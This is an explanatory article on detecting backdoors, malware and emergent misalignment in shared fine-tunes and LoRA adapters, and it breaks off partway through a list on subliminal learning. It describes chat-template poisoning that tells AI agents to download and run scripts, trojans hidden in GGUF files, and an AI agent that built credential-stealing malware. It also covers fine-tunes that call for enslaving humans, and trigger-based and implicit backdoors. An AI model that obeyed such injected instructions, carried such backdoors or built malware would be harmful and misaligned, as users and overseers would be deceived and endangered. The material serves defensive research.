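# Detecting hidden backdoors and misalignment in shared fine-tunes and LoRA adapters

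## How fine-tunes and adapters are made, shared and corrupted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People who want such a model for a particular job, such as sorting support tickets or writing in a house style, usually train it further on a small dataset of their own, and many publish the result. Few who download these models check them closely. An altered model can do well on ordinary tests and still be unsafe. Its publisher may have trained it to respond to a secret phrase, or the extra training may have changed its general behavior in a way that nobody intended or noticed. Finding such faults draws on software security, which has long-established methods for checking who made a file and whether anyone has tampered with it. It also draws on machine-learning research, whose methods for finding out what a model has learned are newer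 and less settled.

### Weights and adapters

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weight matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. The last layer produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly making small adjustments that make the training text more probable. When someone trains a model further, the starting model is called the base model and the result is called a fine-tune. The two normally have the same layers and the same number of weights, with somewhat different values.

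Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new version is a complete copy of the model. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes per copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them:

new weight = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Whoever runs the training chooses r, which is called the rank. For an input x, the layer now outputs Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B starts as all zeros, so the correction BAx has no effect until training changes A and B. A fixed scaling factor multiplies BA and sets the strength of the correction. The LoRA adapter consists of the trained pairs of A and B, one pair for each matrix the publisher chose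 to adapt.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter holds 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix holds r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k, a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. Doubling the rank therefore doubles the file size. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only some of GPT-3's matrices and reduced the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

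Although the file is small, it can shift all 16.8 million entries of W, because BA multiplies out to a full 4096 by 4096 matrix. The rank limits the variety of the change, so for any input, the correction to the layer's output is a mixture of the same 16 directions. Even so, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a rank-16 adapter on a small model had room for both a useful skill and a hidden fault.

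Rank 16 is also typical in practice. In November 2026, *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined the public adapters of seven popular base models and could read a valid LoRA configuration for 7,051 of them. The median rank was 16, and three quarters adapted all seven of the main matrices in each layer. For a base model with eight billion weights, the median adapter file was 160 MiB. At four bytes per weight, that is about 42 million weights, or half a percent of the number in the base model.

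### The hubs

Most of this traffic goes through Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had more than 2 million public models in 2025. Düzgün (2026) scanned every public model repository on the hub in late November 2026 and counted 3,273,389, as reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. A large share of the models descend from a few families. Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, had 151,448 derivatives according to a Hugging Face count quoted by Constellation Research, and 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. The figures for adapters alone are rougher. Kliukovkin cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories, while *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds of thousands.

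Making an adapter takes little skill. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that adding LoRA to an ordinary training script takes two extra commands with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for making adapters. The publisher then uploads a folder containing the trained weights, a configuration file that names the base model and the rank, and usually a model card written by the publisher to describe the adapter.

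A user who downloads the adapter can either merge it into the base model or keep it separate. To merge it, the user computes W + BA once and stores the result, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. To switch adapters, the user subtracts BA and adds the new adapter's product. If the adapter is kept separate, the model computes BAx alongside Wx for every token. This requires 0.8% more multiplications for the 4096 by 4096 matrix above, but it lets one copy of the base model serve many customers, each with a different adapter. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can load and unload adapters while running. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) recorded an average of 4.4 seconds per load on one commercial image-generation service. That leaves little time to inspect an adapter at the moment of use, and none of the 62 multi-adapter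 systems that Kliukovkin surveyed deals with whether to admit an untrusted one.

Merging also makes a model's history harder to trace. A merged model is a full-sized file in which the adapter is no longer separate, although anyone who has the right base model can subtract its weights and recover the change the adapter made, to within rounding. People go on to fine-tune merged models, compress them or merge them with others, and then upload the results. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads on Hugging Face to models that have been through two or more such rounds. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that, across 1.86 million models, model cards tend to get shorter from parent to child and more often consist of template or machine-written text.

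Even the most basic entry, the name of the base model, is unreliable. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether each of 80 randomly chosen public adapters matched its declared base model and whether its correction was large enough to have any effect. Six passed both checks. Of the adapters that would load, 66% had a mismatched base. The test was strict, since it counted Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 as different models, and most of the failures were presumably due to carelessness. But when so many adapters are badly labelled, a malicious one with a wrong label would not stand out. Aharon and colleagues add that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor.

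How much of a hub must be inspected to protect most users depends on how concentrated its downloads are. In Kliukovkin's census, the top 1% of adapters received 30% of a month's downloads and the top tenth received 51%, so inspecting only the top tenth would miss about half of downloads. In the larger snapshot, the top tenth received 94%. The two counts cover different adapters, and Kliukovkin does not treat them as comparable. Under either count, discovering a corrupted adapter late is a serious problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hub can delete its own copy of a file but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

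### Malicious code, backdoors and misalignment

The term "corrupted model" can refer to three different faults. One is malicious code packaged with the model, such as the Windows trojan that Düzgün found at the end of several model files. The weights themselves may be fine. Because the malicious code is an ordinary program, the methods used to find other malware can find it.

A backdoor is in the weights themselves. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it as a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. A model with a backdoor follows one of two policies, depending on whether a trigger T is in the input:

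p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

The baseline is the behaviour that everybody sees and tests. The target is the behaviour the attacker wanted, which may be one fixed sentence or a whole way of behaving, such as writing insecure code. In Lelle's experiment, the adapter was meant to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack an AI application. It was right on about 95% of ordinary test cases, but it classified every attack as harmless when the trigger phrase was placed in front. The definition best fits triggers that are fixed phrases. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, one has to read "T is in x" more loosely, as "x meets the condition T".

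Broad misalignment needs no trigger. The model's baseline policy has shifted, so it gives harmful or deceptive answers on many subjects, including ones far from its training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. A tester who asks varied enough questions has a fair chance of finding it. The same questions could miss a backdoor because none of them contained the trigger T. The two can also combine, because a backdoor's target policy can be broadly misaligned.

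These faults are all hidden, but people also publish harmful models openly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Such models raise a policy question for the hub, but they can be found by their tags, without a detector.

A publisher can plant a backdoor deliberately. In Lelle's account of the threat, the publisher chooses the training data, controls the training, can test the result as often as needed before release, and writes the description. The publisher cannot alter the base model, because the developer's copy is public and anyone can compare the two by their hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. An honest publisher can also pass on a backdoor unknowingly. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attacker who plants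 documents on the web for developers to collect, and a well-meaning user who includes poisoned data without knowing it. They also cite work showing that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, so a model's size does not protect it.

A fine-tune can be harmful even without an attacker. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe before. A publisher's good reputation is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a fine-tune than for a hand-written program. It makes a deliberate backdoor less likely, but does much less to rule out harmful behaviour the publisher didn't intend.

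### Why reading the file is not enough

Source code consists of instructions that a reviewer can read. If a programmer hides a condition in it, such as "when this phrase arrives, skip the password check", that condition is written on some line, and a reviewer who reaches the line can see what it does. Attackers can still make such lines hard to find or understand.

A weights file is a set of labelled tables of numbers and contains no instructions of that kind. The same program runs a good model and a bad one. No single entry represents the trigger. The model's response to a phrase results from millions of multiplications across many layers, using numbers that also produce its legitimate behaviour. The backdoor must be present in the weights, because the weights and the input together determine the probability of every output, and some detectors find statistical traces of it. But a reader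 cannot tell what row 2,000 of a matrix is for by looking at it.

The remaining option is to run the model and watch what it does. According to Lelle, a careful downloader has the adapter's weights, the base model, the stated task, and as many test inputs as they care to write, but not the training data or the trigger. They can't test every possible phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern models often exceed 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, which would take about a billion years to test at a million per second. Models often react to phrases similar to the trigger as well, so the tester may not need the exact phrase, but they still have to find one close to it.

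### How to measure a detector

Nobody can tell for certain from a model's file whether it has been corrupted, so every practical detector is probabilistic, and a few standard measures describe how reliable it is. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of corrupted models that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags wrongly. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

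Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and the user sets the threshold above which a model is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more corrupted models but also flags more clean ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

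Lelle's detector, which tries a set of test phrases on an adapter, reached an AUC of 1 when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, the AUC was about 0.92, and the detector could catch 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. But the test covered only 34 adapters, too few to rule out a false-positive rate that would be unacceptable for a hub. A detector that wrongly flags 8% of clean adapters would have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a sample of 34 clean ones, and the chance would be higher here because many of the 34 were poisoned.

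On a large hub, even a detector with a low false-positive rate will flag many good adapters. Suppose that 150 out of 150,000 adapters have a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 135 of the bad adapters and about 1,500 good ones. Someone then has to check the flagged adapters to find the roughly one in twelve that has a backdoor.

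## Malware found in Hugging Face model files in late 2026

### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, writing for the security project Malspark, searched the 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face for hidden malware. Each repository is a folder where a publisher keeps one model's files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories, about 7%, held models in the GGUF format. GGUF is popular with people who run models on their own computers because one file holds the weights, a table of settings and a chat template.

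The scan found five malicious models, all GGUF files, from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. Both accounts advertised their models as uncensored, meaning that someone had removed the safeguards. By 27 November the five had 2,428 downloads. The hub doesn't count how many people downloaded them, and nobody has established how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

Both accounts misused the chat template. A language model takes in one continuous piece of text. The template is a small program that assembles this text from the conversation and marks which parts came from the user and which from the model. The software that runs the model applies the template before every reply. A template can also add text to the model's input that never appears in the chat window. In chat-template poisoning, an attacker uses this to insert harmful instructions without having to change the model's weights.

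The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model aimed at people who work in security. When a user's message included the trigger, a very common English phrase, the model's template inserted a fake system instruction. This told any AI agent with command-line access to download a script from the internet and run it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that this worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

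Mir2k combined the template with a second hiding place, the end of the GGUF file. The first part of a GGUF file records where each table of weights begins and ends. The usual programs read only those ranges, so they ignore anything after the last table and the model works normally. Mir2k put a Windows trojan there that could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command, and the trojan ran only if the user copied and executed that command.

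Mir2k uploaded the two files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced both templates on 26 November. A reviewer who read the templates on the 25th would have found nothing wrong, although a check for extra bytes at the end of the file would still have exposed the trojan. A company that kept using the version it had reviewed would not have received the later template. According to KIberblick, Mir2k was a new account that had also created twelve empty repositories named after expected models that had not yet been released. The account's owner presumably meant to fill them once users began searching for those names.

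Both hiding places were already known. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues (2026) with testing the attack, including versions with a trigger phrase, on 18 models. The attacks that Düzgün found came sixteen months after Pillar's demonstration.

The timdedid models fit the earlier definition of a backdoor if one treats the template and the weights as a single system, since they behaved normally until the trigger appeared in the input. But the trigger condition was written in the template, where a reviewer could read it, and it was easy to remove. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, flags suspicious templates and extra bytes without running the model, and can then rebuild a clean file with identical weights. A fault in the weights themselves has no comparably simple repair.

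### Counterfeit models that carried programs

Two other security companies reported attacks on Hugging Face users that autumn, and in both cases the attackers used a setting called trust_remote_code. Some models need Python code that the standard software does not include, so their publishers supply it in the repository. Turning the setting on allows that code to run. The code runs before any weights load, so the attack does not require a working model in the repository.

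In October, Pluto Security reported counterfeits of Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 repositories from seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

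In this case, some evidence points to real victims. Pluto's researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. They estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. So little money from 32,000 downloads suggests that most downloads did not lead to a lasting infection. The high download count is still a concern, because users often take downloads as a sign that a model is good.

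JFrog's report came out on 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how a new account published what looked like a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.2 but contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded the files. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the repository under the direction of a person JFrog could not identify. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test set off the program and published the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second repository that contained no weights. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim.

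### Takedowns and surviving copies

Hugging Face acted quickly once it knew about a problem. It disabled all 13 repositories in the JFrog case on the day they appeared. It had disabled the five GGUF models for breaking its content policy by 28 November, the day after Düzgün published. The first of them had been online for about a week, and Faisal reports that the download count had reached 2,807 by then, up 379 from Düzgün's report.

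The Qwen2 counterfeits lasted longer. Pluto found the first wave only because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese model hub ModelScope deleted the accounts involved. Another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular counterfeit, but a copy from a different account was still available.

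On 29 November KIberblick found a copy of one of the removed timdedid models in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file. The hub also cannot remove copies of the Mir2k models that people saved before 26 November. These copies contain the trojan but not the template that tells users how to start it, so an owner who tests one by chatting with the model will see nothing unusual.

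### What the hub scans for

Much of Hugging Face's scanning deals with an older problem, the pickle format. Pickle is Python's standard way of saving data, and PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, has long used it to save model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that these instructions can run arbitrary code, so opening a stranger's pickle file is about as risky as running a stranger's program. The hub's scanner reads the instructions without executing them, lists the outside functions the file would call, and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face describes this as "not 100% foolproof". In December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* disclosed three flaws that let malicious models past PickleScan, a widely used scanner of this type.

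According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub also scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV each time a publisher uploads a change, and users see a warning if any file fails. Cisco has agreed to provide this scanning with an updated version of ClamAV. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits the virus scan to files smaller than 2 GB, which may leave a large gap in coverage. Mir2k's first model has nine billion weights, so its file would be 2.25 GB even at two bits per weight.

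Outside companies also check model files. JFrog scans them for malicious code, and its scanner is designed to reduce false positives because some harmless models also contain code, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Protect AI's scanner looks for attacks that use pickle, Keras (another machine-learning library) and other formats, according to Hugging Face's page about it. VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files, announced a partnership with the hub in October 2025.

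These checks did not stop the attacks described above. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners both missed the counterfeit Qwen2 models. According to Antipov, they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the harmful part was ordinary Python code. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k files either. Düzgün found what the scanners missed by looking in the right places, including 572,184 chat templates that he read with a program. A hub could do the same for every new upload, and would have to repeat the check whenever a publisher changed a template.

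The safetensors file format, which Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, eliminates some of these risks. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited it, according to an older Hugging Face post. A safetensors file contains only tensors (the tables of numbers that hold the weights) and a description of them, so opening it does not run any code from the file. The loading software also rejects a file if the tensors don't fill it exactly, so Mir2k could not have attached its trojan to the end of a safetensors file in the same way.

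The protection safetensors offers covers only the weights file. The model still comes with a chat template, usually in a separate file, and its repository can still include Python code. The weights themselves can also contain malware. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights. This malware does nothing until another program extracts it, but a safetensors loader would not detect it because the weights are still valid numbers.

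### Backdoors in the weights

The checks described so far would all miss a backdoor trained into a fine-tune or LoRA adapter if the file was saved as safetensors and the chat template was left unchanged. The file would be valid, with no extra bytes, no code and nothing for an antivirus program to compare with its list of known malware. The checks would also miss a fine-tune whose general behaviour had become harmful by accident, because none of them involves running the model and looking at its answers.

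So Düzgün's count of five doesn't measure how many fine-tunes on the hub have corrupted behaviour, which could be zero or many thousands. Five is probably too low even as a count of malware, because the techniques he describes apply only to templates and spare space in GGUF files, and the Qwen2 counterfeits used neither.

None of the three investigations reported a backdoor trained into a model's weights. The harmful part was always a program, a script or a template. Lelle's poisoned adapters did have learned backdoors, but Lelle made them for an experiment. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that learned backdoors are rare on the hub, because all three investigations were unlikely to notice one. Düzgün's scan did not run any models, and JFrog and Pluto were investigating malicious code.

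A better reason to expect few learned backdoors for now is that attackers have easier options. A malicious script needs no training and takes effect as soon as someone runs it. A poisoned template provides a trigger and a hidden response, much as a learned backdoor does, and an attacker can add one to any popular model in minutes. A learned backdoor can only change the model's output, so it is useful to an attacker only where a bad output does damage, for example when the model writes code or screens messages for attacks. Its main advantage is that it is harder to find, which will matter more if hubs start to check templates and scripts properly.

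Hugging Face sometimes removes a model because of what it can do, but the known example was easy to identify. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October the hub took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for offensive hacking. The hub's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. Similar models stayed up, including some also marketed for attacks, and the company did not respond when asked why. But someone who hides a backdoor in a fine-tune will describe the model as ordinary, so the hub would have to test it to find the backdoor.

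## Fine-tunes that become misaligned beyond their training task

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues showed how a publisher could unknowingly release a harmful fine-tune. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code, and it then gave hostile and dangerous answers on everyday subjects. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Researchers have since made fine-tunes that are misaligned only in certain contexts, and have passed traits from one model to another through training data with no visible connection to the trait. These results limit what a hub could learn by asking publishers for their training data.

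### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a conference talk about the study he co-wrote, Evans says that each example in the dataset starts with a user, apparently a novice, asking for simple Python code. The assistant returns code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the dataset has 6,000 examples and that its makers removed any comments or variable names that hinted at a security problem.

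Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. Most of the answers were normal, but the model sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis, or gave dangerous advice.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence (whether it made sense). An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions, but 6% on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues registered the 48 questions in advance but chose the eight afterwards, because those questions drew interesting behaviour from the model.

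The lower figure is the better guide for an auditor who asks new questions. If each answer had an independent 6% chance of being misaligned, a sample of fifty would contain at least one misaligned answer about 95% of the time. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code, so even a few misaligned answers are a strong warning sign.

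In the control experiments, models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed aligned on these tests if the user in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seemed to depend on the assistant harming users by giving them insecure code they hadn't asked for.

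Betley and colleagues also made a jailbroken model by fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. Unlike that model, the insecure-code model still refused most such requests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the insecure-code model refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the secure-code model refused 99.0%. A hub that screened fine-tunes by refusal rate would have accepted both.

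Evans's tentative explanation is that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to give a novice bad code without a warning, so each training step that makes the bad code more probable may also make the assistant slightly more malicious in general. The model could fit the training data by being malicious only when it writes code, but nothing in the data trains it to stay well-behaved elsewhere.

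In a further version, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the request contained a trigger and secure code otherwise. The model showed broad misalignment only when the trigger was present. This is a backdoor of the kind described earlier, whose target policy is misaligned on many subjects. Evans notes that most of the training examples in such a dataset can be good, which makes the bad behaviour harder to detect.

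### Small models and a single adapter

The effect was weak in the first open-weight models tested. The most affected, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time. Such frequent incoherence makes the model hard to study, and its misaligned answers might come from general damage to the model.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got a much cleaner effect by training on text instead of code. They had GPT-4o write three datasets in which users ask innocent questions and receive bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Their best models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. All nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tried, the smallest with half a billion weights, became misaligned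 to some degree with each of the three datasets. The effect also appeared when they trained every weight in the model, so it does not depend on LoRA.

They then looked for the smallest change that would cause misalignment. They trained a single rank-1 adapter on one matrix in layer 24 of a 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion weights. A rank-1 adapter can only push the layer's output along one fixed direction. With a higher learning rate and a larger scaling factor, the model still gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on the sports data, 16% on the medical data and 21.5% on the financial data. A hub therefore can't assume that an adapter is safe because it is small or low-rank.

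It is debatable whether this misalignment is broad. One reader of the post objected that bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are both bad advice, so the model had not generalised far, and that generalisation from code to advice had turned out to be weak. Turner and colleagues replied that it is a considerable leap from recommending the wrong vitamin to telling a user to murder her husband. They had also checked whether the misaligned answers stayed on the training topic, and found that 90% of those from the extreme-sports model did not mention sport. The objection matters in practice because an auditor who knows the training topic is more likely to expose the problem with questions close to it.

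These models may also differ from what a normal publisher would produce. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) applied a stricter test of coherence, asking models the same question several times and checking whether their answers contradicted each other. Leading commercial models rarely contradicted themselves, but narrow fine-tunes made for research often did, including on questions about AI safety. A detector that works on such fine-tunes might be detecting their general instability.

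### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein measured how reliably training on insecure code produces the effect. They fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 open-weight models, which ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured misalignment as the difference between the two versions' scores, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little.

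To meet the criterion, a model had to show a statistically significant difference of this kind in two training runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training). Only two of the 12 models did, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three more showed a significant difference in one run but not the other. Six showed none in either run, and one had usable results for only one run.

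Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. In one DeepSeek run, misalignment appeared only after step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93.3% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it with at least 90% of the task learned.

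That account fits badly with what Evans reports about the original experiment. When he and his colleagues tracked the probability that the model assigned to misaligned answers, a gap between the insecure and secure versions appeared very early in training and then grew gradually. The two findings may be compatible, because a probability can rise long before enough answers change to produce a significant difference in a sample. If so, stopping early would still leave a shift too small for the test to detect, but it would be a sensible precaution for a publisher.

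The low count of two models in 12 also applies only to code. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. The misalignment appeared 39% of the way through training on average, and stopping early could never prevent it without giving up more than a tenth of the skill. They attribute this to the overlap between medical harm and their test sentences, many of which are about safety and harm. Turner and colleagues also found that bad advice affected every model they tried.

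Other work has added to the disagreement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They scored each behaviour by how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tune had used up:

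Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a base model gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time and its fine-tune did so 26% of the time, Δ would be 0.16 / 0.9, or about 0.18. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-weight Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, but they tested no models larger than 70 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein did find a relationship, though it depends heavily on a few models with more than 200 billion weights. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its unusual architecture, which prevented the adapter from modifying large parts of the model.

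Domingues and colleagues also ran Betley's eight questions on the same fine-tunes. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions, although their discrimination had risen by an average of 0.18 on the scale above. Those fine-tuned on wrong mathematics also averaged zero, but their deception had risen by 0.31. The eight questions are a fair guide to the overall amount of misalignment, but an auditor who used only them would have passed some models that had changed in ways users would notice.

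*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment, and recovery from it, also depended on seemingly minor properties of the training examples. In another study of open-weight models, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate of misalignment stayed well under 1%. Overall, there is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned, and that training on bad advice does so far more reliably than training on bad code. There is no good estimate of how often this happens on a hub, because these researchers all trained their own models, usually on data that was bad throughout, and did not sample models that others had published.

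### Triggers that nobody planted

Real training sets are more likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then used a system prompt (text a developer places before the conversation) to request answers to the same questions formatted as Python strings. With just 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of those answers were misaligned.

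The model had learned to behave badly in contexts that resembled the bad part of its training data. A request for a Python string was similar enough to trigger this behavior, although nobody had trained the model to respond to Python strings. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

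One of the original controls had the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on that control's data, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. The model looked aligned on the standard questions, as Betley and colleagues' models had, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

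These are backdoors by the definition given earlier, although nobody chose the trigger, which is a set of loosely related contexts. An auditor who knows what a fine-tune was trained on can test for them by rewriting ordinary questions to resemble that data, but one who has only a short or machine-written model card would have to guess what the data looked like.

### Implicit backdoors

In "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" (December 2025), Betley and colleagues produced a backdoor from examples that are harmless individually, unlike the poisonous recipes, which would alarm anyone who read them. They wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. For example, the answer to a question about a favourite composer is Wagner. Every question included the same instruction to put the answer between two unusual tags. They mixed these with about 3,000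 ordinary examples, so that the biographical ones made up 3% of the data, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the mixture.

The model took on the character that the 90 facts pointed to only when the prompt included the formatting instruction. Otherwise, it identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data and asked for their name in the special format, 31% of the answers contained "Hitler". The models also gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions, which are unrelated to Hitler's life.

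This is an implicit backdoor. The training data contains the trigger, which is the formatting instruction, but not the harmful behaviour, which comes from what the model learned about Hitler before the fine-tuning. A reviewer who read all 90 examples together might well work out whom they describe, but one who found them scattered among 3,000 others and checked each for harmful content would have no reason to reject any of them.

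A trigger can generalise in a similar way. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a coding model trained to insert vulnerabilities when its context suggests that it is working alongside other AI agents. The researchers trained it on a broad set of clues to this situation but left out five types, such as chatter between agents in a log file. On those five, the model inserted vulnerabilities 97.6% of the time according to one checker and 66% according to a stricter one. A model trained on a narrower set of clues did so only 18.5% of the time. The broad dataset was also larger, so the variety of clues may not fully explain the difference. A reviewer would find vulnerable code in this dataset but could not compile a complete list of triggers from it.

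### Subliminal learning

With subliminal learning, even a reviewer who reads all the examples together may find nothing. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A system prompt gives one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of wolves.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
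3. A filter discards every output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

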